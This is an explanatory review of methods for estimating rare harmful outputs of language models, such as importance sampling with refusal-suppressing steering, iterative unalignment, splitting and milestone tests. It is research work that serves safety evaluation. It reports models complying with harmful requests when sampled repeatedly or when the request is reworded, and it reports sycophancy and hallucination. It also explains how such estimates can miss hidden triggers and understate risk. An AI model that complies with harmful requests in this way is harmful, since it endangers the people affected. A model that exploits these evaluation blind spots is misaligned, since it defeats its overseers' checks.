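A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone sends the same request often enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested this on five small, openly available models, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without any jailbreaks. For each request, they generated one response by always choosing the most likely next token, and sampled 10,000 more at random. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and they counted a response as harmful if it scored at least 0.75.

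| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these harmful answers may be false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. The judge probably does better than that on Olmo-3-7B, since a false-alarm rate of one in 50,000 would explain all of that model's results. It may make more mistakes on the other models, and only reading the flagged responses would show whether it does. Even so, the differences are large enough to suggest that many of the apparent zeros were small probabilities.

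For 82% of the requests, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, which puts an upper limit of about 0.03% on the probability of a harmful answer to each of those requests. Measuring smaller probabilities takes far more samples. If the probability is p, an estimate from n samples has a relative error of about √(1/(np)), so an error of 10% requires about 100/p samples. That is 10 million samples for a probability of one in 100,000, and about 100 billion for one in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the second figure as a reason to look for other methods.

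### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of responses needed by drawing them from an altered model, the *proposal*, that often shows the target behaviour. The evaluator then weights each response to correct for the alteration.

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes response x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if the response shows the target behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

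p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The two sums are equal because Q(x) cancels. The first is the average of h over responses from the original model, and the second is the average of h multiplied by the weight P(x)/Q(x) over responses from the proposal. The evaluator can therefore sample n responses from the proposal, add up the weights of the harmful ones and divide by n. This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its expected value is p.

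Suppose a model responds harmfully to a request once in 10,000 times, and an altered model makes every harmful response 2,000 times as likely. Then 20% of the altered model's responses are harmful, and each of these has a weight of 1/2,000. In 1,000 samples there would be about 200 harmful responses with a total weight of 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in 10,000. A test with 1,000 samples from the original model would probably have found no harmful responses.

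To calculate a response's weight, the evaluator runs the response through both models and records the probability each assigns to every token. For each token, the evaluator divides the original model's probability by the altered model's, then multiplies these ratios together to get the weight. Small differences compound. If the altered model makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, it makes the whole response about 14,000 times more likely.

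The altered model's probability Q(x) must be above zero for every harmful response x that the original model can produce. Truncated sampling from the altered model can break this condition, and the estimate then leaves out every harmful response that contains a token the truncation removed. The original model's probability P(x) should also reflect the sampling settings of the real product.

### How many samples a proposal saves

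The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal p, so one sample would give p exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, but a good proposal approximates it by producing harmful responses often and raising the probability of all of them by about the same factor.

Yang and colleagues derive a formula that separates these two aims. If g is the share of the proposal's responses that are harmful, and c is the coefficient of variation of their weights (the standard deviation divided by the mean), then

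relative variance = (1/n) × [(1 − g)/g + c²/g]

The relative error is the square root of this expression. The first term is large when harmful responses are rare under the proposal, and the second is large when their weights are uneven. With g at 20% and c at 2, the sum in brackets is 24, so a relative error of 10% requires 2,400 samples. Plain sampling requires 10 million samples for the same error if the probability of a harmful response is one in 100,000.

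A proposal that produces harmful responses more often can require more samples. If 90% of its responses are harmful but c is 10, the same accuracy takes about 11,000 samples. This can easily happen because a heavily altered model may write harmful responses unlike those the original would give.

### Building a proposal by steering

Angell and colleagues make their proposals by steering, which requires no training. They find a direction associated with refusal by comparing the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, then partly remove that direction as the model runs, so the model refuses less often.

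They then use two techniques to keep the proposal close to the original model. The first is mixing, where each token is drawn from a blend of the two models' probabilities, so the proposal can produce anything the original could. Mixing also limits the weight, but the limit is weak for long responses. With an equal blend, each token can multiply the weight by at most 2, so the limit over 100 tokens is 2¹⁰⁰.

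The second technique is switching, where the steered model writes only the first part of a response and the original model writes the rest. Tokens sampled from the original model need no reweighting, so the weight depends only on the opening and varies less between samples. Switching works well when the original model usually refuses, because a model that has started to comply will often continue.

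The researchers choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by the *cross-entropy method*. They sample pilot responses using many random combinations of settings and weight the harmful ones as in importance sampling. They then pick the combination that would have made those weighted responses most probable, which is the closest available match to the ideal proposal. They do this with 10% of the requests and use the resulting proposal for all of them. One weakness is that the choice depends entirely on the harmful responses in the pilot. If none of the pilot settings produce a particular kind of harmful response, the procedure does not favour a proposal that would produce it.

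### Tests of the method

Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with those from 10,000 plain samples per request. Importance sampling gave similar answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. In a separate comparison, 500 samples from the proposal revealed more requests with a non-zero probability than 1,000 plain samples did.

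This reduction in samples is much smaller than in the worked example. At a probability of one in 10,000, an estimate from 10,000 plain samples has a relative error of about 100%. For a proposal that produces harmful responses 20% of the time, matching that error with 500 samples corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about 10. The reduction is still useful, but an estimate with this much error gives little more than the order of magnitude.

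The comparison is also weak evidence about the lowest probabilities. The researchers left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples had found nothing, because there was no positive figure to compare with. These made up 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, and they are the ones for which an evaluator would most want a better method. Leaving them out also makes some of the remaining reference figures too high. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 samples, and if it does, the reference figure is at least ten times the true one.

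The researchers tried the same approach on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), both of which can follow a harmless question. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 20 questions for each behaviour, including one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. A response counted only if the judge also rated it as coherent, so nonsense from an over-steered model did not inflate the results. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination in both models.

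All these tests used single replies from models that do not reason before answering. In principle, the method extends to reasoning models if the weight includes the reasoning tokens as well as the answer tokens. This could make the product thousands of factors long and the weights much more uneven. Conversations add another difficulty because they require simulating the user's replies.

The method also requires access to the model's internals. A developer can apply it to its own models, but an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot steer the model or calculate the weights.

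### Errors by the judge

In importance sampling, a false alarm can distort the estimate much more than a harmful response that the judge misses. In the example with a probability of one in 10,000, each harmful response has a weight of 1/2,000, while each refusal has a weight of about 1.25 because refusals are slightly rarer under the proposal than under the original model. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 2,400 samples, that error adds about five in 10,000 to the estimate, which is five times the true probability.

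On average, a judge's false-alarm rate on ordinary responses adds to the estimate, just as it does in plain sampling. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 cannot be used to measure a probability of one in a million, whichever altered model is sampled. An evaluator can easily find the worst errors by sorting the flagged responses by weight and reading the heaviest ones, since a few of them may account for most of the estimate.

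Harmful responses that the judge misses lower the estimate, as they do in plain sampling. If the judge handles one style of harmful response badly, the problem may be harder to notice here, because the altered model may produce very few examples of that style.

### How the method can fail without warning

Suppose, as before, that the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times. One in ten of these answers is a plain list of instructions, and the rest are stories. An evaluator builds a proposal model that writes harmful lists 20% of the time and harmful stories only once in a million times.

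A set of 2,400 samples will contain about 480 lists and has a 99.8% chance of containing no stories. When there are none, the lists have equal weights and the estimate is about one in 100,000, a tenth of the true figure. The relative error calculated from the sample appears to be only 4%.

The estimate is still unbiased. About one run in 400 includes a story, and because each story has a weight of 90, that run gives an estimate about 375 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates when averaged over thousands of runs, but an evaluator normally does only one run.

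A common diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, calculated from the weights wᵢ as

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all the weights are the same, and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. A low value is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high value is only weak evidence in its favour. In the example, the effective sample size of the harmful responses is the full 480, because the stories that would reveal the problem never appeared. Yang and colleagues point out that the true unevenness of the weights can be arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high. In one simple simulation, their proposal concentrated on one side of the harmful region, so most batches missed the other side and gave variance estimates that were far too low.

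Importance sampling can support a lower limit on the rate of harmful responses more easily than an upper one. The weights are never negative and the estimate is right on average, so it is 20 or more times the true rate in at most 5% of runs. If the judge raises no false alarms, dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower limit with 95% confidence, however poorly the altered model was chosen. No similar rule limits how far the estimate can fall below the true rate.

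One safeguard is to draw half of the responses from the original model and calculate the weights for the combined distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, which prevents the enormous overestimates. But a kind of harmful response that the altered model never produces can appear only in the half from the original model. If it does not appear among 2,400 responses, the original model's probability of producing it could still be as high as 0.25%, the same limit that 1,200 plain samples would give.

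It also helps to build several proposals in different ways, such as steering, prompting and further training. If their estimates disagree, at least one is probably missing some harmful responses, and the higher estimate is usually more credible once someone has checked the responses with the largest weights. Agreement is more reassuring when the harmful responses come in many styles, though all the proposals could still miss the same ones.

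A result of exactly zero means that none of the responses sampled from the altered model counted as harmful. If the altered model refused nearly every time, the steering was too weak, and the zero is almost no evidence about the original model. If it usually attempted the task and failed, the original model may lack the ability, although heavy steering can also damage an ability that the original model has.

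### A zero for one wording

The per-prompt probability applies only to one exact wording and can change dramatically when someone rephrases the request. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to write 25 paraphrases of each request, without telling it to get round refusals. Grok-3 declined to rephrase four requests because of biological risks, which left 309. The researchers estimated the probability of a harmful response for each of the 7,725 paraphrases.

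One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was 0.0 with the original wording but 0.14 with one paraphrase, which mainly replaced making someone "feel inferior" with ways to "degrade" them. For Phi-4, the estimate for the same request rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst paraphrase.

The very low starting figures are uncertain because no plain test could confirm them, but the high ones are easy to check. For each of 100 requests, the researchers drew 100 plain samples for the original wording and 100 for its worst paraphrase. With Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original wordings produced at least one harmful response, compared with 61% of the worst paraphrases. The share rose from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

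Some of the increase comes from picking the worst of 25. A few paraphrases also changed the request. One user wanted to "trick" a company into giving a refund, but the paraphrase left out the trick and asked for help to "proceed legally". A model that helps with the second version has not necessarily failed. But most of the published examples keep the original meaning, and a few exceptions can't easily explain an increase this large.

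To assess a request, an evaluator has to test many wordings of it, because sampling more responses to a safe wording will not reveal a risky one. Estimating how common risky prompts are in real use, or how bad the worst of a billion prompts might be, requires sampling prompts as well as responses.

### Changing a response step by step

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach rare responses without building an altered model. They start with an ordinary response, cut it at a random point and have the original model write a new ending. A score measures how close each version is to the rare behaviour. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the old one. If it scores lower, it does so with probability

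exp(−b × fall in score)

where b is the strength of the bias. With b at 0.5, for instance, a fall of 4 points has a 14% chance of acceptance. Repeating this thousands of times produces a chain of responses, a technique known as *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. The researchers run chains with increasingly strong biases and combine them with plain samples. Because the strength of each bias is known, a statistical method can reweight the combined responses to recover their original probabilities.

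They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and looked for text that was unusually hard to read. The chains and plain sampling each used about 400 million tokens, but the chains reached scores whose probabilities were orders of magnitude too low for plain sampling to measure. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full size, so those estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

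The search also found behaviour that nobody had specified. Some of the hardest text to read was extremely repetitive, such as a story about a character called "Trurururu" that repeated "ru" dozens of times. The model gave this text a surprisingly high probability even though the text was nothing like the model's training data. An evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour could find unexpected failures in the same way.

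This method needs only the model's responses, not its weights or token probabilities. But the evaluator must be able to make the model continue from a partial response, which not every service allows. *RareTrap*, a method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), also works without access to the model's internals. It approaches the target behaviour through a series of increasingly severe events.

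The chain needs a score that improves gradually. A judge that only answers yes or no gives every harmless response the same score, so the score cannot guide the chain among them. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a substitute, such as the number of words that often appear in unsafe text. They also found that strongly biased chains could get stuck on one extreme response, because almost every change made the score worse.

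To detect this, they run several chains, compare the variation between chains with the variation within each one, and discard the results if the chains differ too much. But chains that have all missed the same kind of response will still give similar results, so this check has the same weakness as the effective sample size.

### Training a proposal

Yang and colleagues train their proposal with a procedure they call *iterative unalignment*. Steering usually needs examples of the target behaviour, which may be hard to get if the behaviour is very rare. Iterative unalignment instead uses a *surrogate*, a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the behaviour, even before the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour is producing a certain word, the surrogate can be the probability the model gives that word at each step.

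Each round of training samples responses from the current proposal and adjusts its parameters to raise the surrogate. A penalty keeps the proposal from moving too far from the original model. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal produces the event in only a few easy ways, and the estimate of the total probability is too low. If it is too strong, the event stays rare. The procedure therefore adjusts the penalty during training according to how uneven the observed importance weights are. After training, the evaluator draws new responses from the final proposal and weights them as usual.

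Testing the method on extremely rare events required knowing their true probabilities. Most tests used the appearance of a particular token as the event, because every ordinary response then provides information even if the token is absent. At each step the model assigns a probability to that token coming next, and adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears. With about a million responses, this measured a probability of four in a billion to within 1%. Evaluators could do the same for a dangerous action that always begins with one specific token, such as the name of a forbidden tool.

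The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million in 50-token GPT-2 responses, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even with training included, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

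Training the altered model takes more compute than it saves when the event is relatively common. When three given words had to appear in order and did so in about one in 400 responses, the method needed 12 times fewer samples than plain sampling but about 59 times as much compute overall. At a probability of about one in 800,000, it needed 35 times less compute. The gains were smaller when the words could appear in any order, because the altered model had to cover more ways of producing the event.

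Yang and colleagues also compared their method with the chains of Dorman and colleagues on five tokens in GPT-2's responses. The table gives the number of responses per 100 million that contain each token.

| True frequency | Estimate from chains | Estimate from iterative unalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 61,594 | 60,048 | 61,927 |
| 1,146 | 740 | 748 |
| 178 | 0 | 242 |
| 11.8 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 1.3 |

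The chains gave three false zeros after 128,000 responses each, even though they could pass the usual check for agreement. They made the second token only about six times as common as in plain sampling, which suggests that the bias was too weak. The researchers used the same settings for every token. Stronger biases might have worked better, but they could also have caused the chains to get stuck. The result is therefore better evidence that this kind of search can give false zeros than it is of how well the search can work.

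Scoring these methods by relative squared error can make one that nearly always underestimates look better than one that is roughly right but sometimes too high. An estimate of zero has an error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. Yang and colleagues found a token for which their estimates were the worst of those they plotted, but the apparent improvement in squared error was the largest. They now measure error by the ratio of the estimate to the true value, on a logarithmic scale, and treat an estimate of zero as having infinite error.

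None of their events was a realistic safety failure, and finding a surrogate for one could be difficult because it has to respond to every important way the behaviour can happen. A surrogate that is too broad only wastes samples, but one that is too narrow causes underestimates that the penalty cannot correct. For example, if an agent might destroy data, a surrogate based on the usual delete command would miss cases where the agent overwrites the files with a script.

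### Keeping the original model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need a proposal. The original model writes many responses at once, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method uses the model's internal activity, or a score, to group partial responses that seem to be heading in the same direction. It then copies some responses in the small groups and drops some from the large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

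Suppose 1,000 partial responses each start with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look as if they might become harmful. Those ten have a total weight of 0.01. The method could replace them with 500 copies that split this weight equally, so each has a weight of 0.00002, and keep 500 of the others. If five of the 500 copies end in a harmful response, their weights add up to a probability of one in 10,000.

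The estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator forms the groups. All the text comes from the original model, so if the definition of the target behaviour changes, the evaluator can also use the same responses for a new count. A proposal trained for the old definition might rarely produce the newly defined behaviour. Liu and colleagues found the method more efficient than plain sampling in tests on several safety-related tasks.

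The method still depends on recognising the right partial responses. If one of the 500 that looked harmless turns out harmful, it adds about 0.002 to the estimate, 20 times as much as the other five harmful responses combined. If harmful responses usually look ordinary at first, half of the sampling goes to the wrong partial responses and the estimate may well be zero.

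## Estimating how often rare inputs or long chains of steps lead to failure

If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, its failure rate depends entirely on which prompts it receives, so the evaluator has to estimate how common the unsafe prompts are. Success at a long, dangerous agent task can also be rare, because the agent may have to get through several hard stages in a row. In both cases, researchers have tried to estimate the probability of the rare event from more common events that lead up to it.

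### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on a problem where they could check the answers. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, that always chose the most likely next token. The inputs came from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, random sequences of English words and fragments of computer code. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token next.

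To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens at random from those with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With that many runs, plain sampling has a 94% chance of never producing a token whose probability is one in a million.

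A single token is a poor stand-in for a dangerous action because a developer could block it with a filter. The inputs were also unrealistic because the researchers drew each token independently of the others. In principle, the event could be anything a program can check, such as another model classifying the output as buggy.

Wu and Hilton suggest applying such methods to a distribution wide enough to give at least a small probability to every input the model might meet in deployment. Suppose one kind of input makes up one in 10,000 of a wide distribution, and the failure rate over the whole distribution is one in a billion. The failure rate on that kind of input is then at most one in 100,000, even if that kind becomes the most common in real use. An evaluator could make this argument without knowing which kinds will become common, but only with a reliable estimate of the one-in-a-billion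 rate.

### Searching for inputs

Two of the methods use importance sampling, but they alter the distribution of inputs instead of the model. The first calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target token's score on average, and then draws the most helpful tokens more often. If pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, and sᵢ(x) is its average effect on the score, the new probability is proportional to

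pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

where a smaller T changes the distribution more. This method treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations, such as an output that appears only when the last two input tokens match.

The second method scores whole inputs. It replaces one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change so that most of the inputs it visits give the target token a high score. The chains of Dorman and colleagues accept or reject changes to responses in much the same way.

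Both methods estimate the probability by adding up the weights of the inputs that produced the target token. If the search never finds such an input, the estimate is exactly zero. That is little evidence about the true probability, because an event's probability can be easy to calculate even when examples of it are very hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. In a variation on this, a model fails only when the hash of the prompt begins with 40 binary zeros. About one prompt in a trillion would do that, which anyone who knew the rule could calculate in seconds. A search would still need about a trillion attempts to find one, because finding a prompt whose hash begins with 39 zeros doesn't help it find one with 40.

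### Extrapolating from the model's activity

A third method, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to it, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token. It does not need to find an input that causes the event.

In Wu and Hilton's main version, the activity is a list of 512 numbers that the model computes just before it scores the possible next tokens. They split each list into two parts that add up to the original. One part lies along a direction that pushes the model towards the target token, and the other contains everything else. They then combine the first part from one input with the second part from another. This turns n inputs into n² artificial combinations, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion. By sorting the first parts, they can count, without checking each combination, how many would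 produce the token.

Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is that large on one input in 1,000. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, each part is probably large once or twice, but on different inputs, so the token never appears. A few of the million combinations will have both parts large, which gives an estimate of around one in a million.

That is correct if the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. The estimate is too high if the two parts are never large on the same input, because the true probability is then zero, and too low if they tend to be large together.

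In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both search methods did better than activation extrapolation, and all three did better than plain sampling. The search that treated positions separately did best on the smaller models, and the one that scored whole inputs did best on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, is still more interested in activation extrapolation because it might work even when no search can find a failure.

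### How to score an estimate of zero

The ranking depends on how the researchers scored the estimates. Wu and Hilton used the penalty

r − ln r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, and the methods often returned zero. The researchers therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. This turned the zeros into small positive numbers. An evaluator with a real model has no known probabilities to fit, so would be left with the zeros.

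Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this with a penalty that stays finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

∫ₚᵉ (t − p)/(t + c)ᵃ dt

The small constant c keeps the penalty finite, and a sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When a is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives almost the same penalty as one ten times too high. When a is 2 and c is zero, the formula gives the same relative penalties as Wu and Hilton's. To compare events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply each penalty by a power of p, so the same relative error counts about equally for all of them.

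They used this penalty to compare the older methods with their new method, which also works on the model's internal activity. When a was 1.5, the new method beat all the others on the one- and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When a was 2, activation extrapolation beat the new method, though its estimates were no more accurate than before. It usually overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens, and this penalty penalizes overestimates only lightly.

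A safety evaluator can reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side, because an overestimate may lead to unnecessary work or a delayed release, while an underestimate may let a dangerous model through. But activation extrapolation overestimated because of how these small models' activations happened to be distributed, and it might not do so on another model. An evaluator who needs an upper limit therefore cannot rely on a method just because its estimates were usually too high in a benchmark.

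The reference probabilities were also uncertain at the low end. At a probability of one in a billion, only about four of the 4.3 billion inputs produce the token, so the reference probability has a relative error of about 48%. That error is small compared with those of the methods, which were often wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it makes close comparisons on the rarest tokens unreliable.

### Learning which inputs cause failures

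Importance sampling works better if failures share a recognisable feature. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), named for a success rate of 99.999%, looked for such features in school mathematics problems. The researchers created about 100,000 versions of each of nine problems by changing the names and numbers. Three fairly small models answered each version several times, and a version counted as a failure if the most common answer was wrong.

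The failures were surprisingly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from versions with one cup of water, which led the model to convert unnecessarily between cups and teaspoons.

The researchers exploited this with the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues used to choose settings for steering. The method starts by sampling every value equally often, then after each round raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures. After ten rounds, the evaluator uses the resulting distribution for importance sampling. In the best case, plain sampling needed 156 times as many problems to reach the same precision. Most savings were between twofold and twentyfold, and a few cases had none, mainly where failures were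 common and spread over many values.

These savings are somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues tried many sample sizes and reported the most efficient among those whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true failure rate about 99% of the time. They could do this because they had a very precise estimate of the true rate from a huge number of simulated trials. An evaluator would have to choose a sample size without that information.

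The method also can't improve on plain sampling until it finds a failure, because a round without one leaves the distribution unchanged. If the failure rate is one in a million, ten rounds of 10,000 problems have a 90% chance of containing no failures, in which case the method is equivalent to plain sampling. When a model made no mistakes in a million trials, Kim and colleagues reported the ordinary binomial upper limit on its failure rate, about one in 190,000 at 99% confidence.

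Safety evaluators could build similar templates for dangerous requests, with blanks for the language, the topic, the user's stated profession and the format of the answer. If most failures involved one language, for instance, evaluators could estimate the total rate much more efficiently and show the developer what to fix. The estimate would apply only to requests that the template can produce.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

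*Splitting* can start without a single failure, provided that some inputs come closer to failure than others. It needs a score that rises as the model's output approaches the target behaviour. If reaching the final score requires passing a series of lower thresholds, the probability of the event is

P(event) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, given 1) × … × P(event, given the last threshold)

Six steps with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In practice the evaluator proceeds as follows:

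1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the chosen distribution, run the model on each and score the outputs.
2. Set the first threshold so that the best 100 inputs pass it. The first factor is then 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 inputs to produce 900 new ones, keeping only changes that stay above the threshold, and accept or reject them in a way that preserves the original distribution among such inputs.
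4. Set the next threshold at the best 100 of the new 1,000, and repeat until the threshold reaches the target behaviour.

For an event with a probability of one in a million, this takes about 5,500 runs of the model. If the samples at each step were independent, the estimate would have a relative error of about 23%, and plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to match that. The actual reduction in runs is smaller because the new inputs resemble the ones they came from, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent inputs.

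Parulekar and Liu's new method is a form of splitting that changes the model's internal activity instead of its input. It measures progress by the gap between the target token's score and that of its strongest competitor, which changes gradually even while the output stays the same. This avoids most of the zero estimates that the input searches returned. However, the method can reach patterns of activity that no real input would cause, and it relies on a distribution fitted to normal activity. When that distribution had the wrong shape, particularly for the hexadecimal strings, some estimates were far too low.

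### Splitting with whole responses

RareTrap, the method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applies splitting to complete responses. The researchers tested two behaviours that waste computing power: writing at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. They scored repetition from 0 to 1 by the share of two-, three- and four-token sequences that had already appeared in the response. Both behaviours suit splitting well because they come in degrees.

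The researchers wanted prompts they could change gradually, so they drew 200 random numbers and used a small language model's vocabulary to convert them into 40 tokens. A slight change in the numbers changes some of the tokens. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Behaviour | Thresholds | Estimated probability | Responses used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Length | 3,706, then 20,000 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
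| OLMo-3-7B | Length | 479, 992, then 20,000 | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Length | 878, 1,719, 8,118, then 20,000 | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| Qwen3-14B | Repetition | 0.38, 0.57, 0.65, then 0.99 | 0.041% | 3,700 |

For Qwen3-14B, three steps had a probability of 0.1 each, and 41% of the final set then reached the target, which gives an estimate of 0.1³ × 0.41, or 0.041%. The last step was a big jump because once a prompt led to a repetition score of about 0.65, the model often went on to repeat itself almost completely. Splitting could handle this jump because milder repetition came first.

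According to the paper's summary, RareTrap needs as few as 200 responses. That figure comes from cases where at least 10% of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour and no splitting took place. The rarer cases took between 1,900 and 3,700 responses. Even at the lowest estimated rate, 0.023%, plain sampling with the same number of responses would have had a better than even chance of finding at least one case.

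The researchers caution that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviours occur in deployment. Real users don't write prompts by random sampling, and the results depended heavily on which small model supplied the vocabulary. For one model, changing the vocabulary source reduced the estimated probability of an overlong response from 55% to under 1%. The probabilities are still useful for comparing models tested on the same distribution. To check accuracy, the researchers repeated four of the estimates five times each, and the averages agreed with plain sampling. They make no claims about accuracy at probabilities too low for plain sampling to check.

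### Failures that come without warning

Splitting fails when nothing measurable happens on the way to the event. Suppose a model behaves safely unless the prompt contains a certain code word, which appears in one prompt in a million. A prompt with most of the code word's letters right gets the same harmless response as any other. The first 1,000 prompts have a 0.1% chance of including the code word. If none of them does, a yes-or-no judge gives them all the same score, so the method has no best 10% to keep.

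A graded score can make the problem harder to notice. Suppose the judge rates responses from harmless to extremely dangerous, and some prompts about chemistry lead to slightly risky answers. Splitting would produce more and more prompts about chemistry, with steadily rising scores. But the code word might appear mainly in prompts about travel, so the method would seem to be working while its estimate left out the main danger. As with importance sampling, several runs could agree because they all followed the same path.

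ARC notes that splitting still has to find inputs that cause the event, so it has the same basic weakness as search. Plain sampling is inefficient, but a prompt's score doesn't affect its chance of being included. It therefore makes sense to keep a large plain sample alongside any splitting run and to test suspected triggers directly.

### Tasks with several stages

An agent that attempts a dangerous task usually has to complete several stages, so splitting seems a natural way to estimate its chance of success. Suppose there are five stages, and the agent has a 0.2 chance of passing each one after passing those before it. Its chance of completing the task is 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125. A test of 100 complete runs has a 97% chance of recording no successes. But 100 attempts at a single stage would produce about 20 successes, so the evaluator can measure each stage separately and multiply the results.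 With 100 attempts per stage, the estimate has a relative error of about 45%. Plain sampling would need more than 15,000 complete runs to be as precise.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this *milestone method* for dangerous-capability tests in 2024. They divided each task into milestones and started the agent at each one as if it had already completed the earlier work. Unlike the thresholds in ordinary splitting, the milestones are fixed in advance and may come from a human's idea of how to do the task.

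The method can turn a few failures into a very low upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a four-milestone task on which two early Gemini models had failed all ten attempts at every milestone. If the chance of success were the same at each milestone, the 40 failures would rule out a chance above 8.8% with 97.5% confidence. The limit on the chance of passing all four would then be 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600, and unequal chances would make the product smaller. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation and reported a limit of less than one in 2,700.

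Forty failed attempts at the complete task would have given an upper limit of 8.8% on the success rate. The much lower figures depend on the assumption that an agent has to pass every milestone, and that its chance of passing each one is no higher in a real run than when it starts from the prepared position.

The milestone estimate can be far too low. Suppose a task has five stages, and an agent chooses a good plan in one run out of five and then passes every stage. In the other runs, it chooses a bad plan and fails immediately. If each stage test starts afresh, the agent chooses a new plan each time and passes 20% of the tests at every stage. Multiplying the five pass rates gives an estimate of one in 3,125, but the agent completes the whole task one time in five. Starting each stage from the agent's own earlier successes would help if its files or transcript preserved the plan.

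### Testing the milestone method

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks. The researchers chose coding, computer-terminal and logic tasks in which each stage depended on the one before. They tested GPT-4o on most of the tasks and the older GPT-3.5 on the easier ones. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and sampled each milestone 100 times, starting from runs that had passed the previous one.

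The estimates were accurate when a complete run counted as successful only if it passed every milestone in order. The true rate was then outside the 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When any run with the correct final answer counted, the true rate was outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low because the agents had sometimes reached the answer without passing all the milestones.

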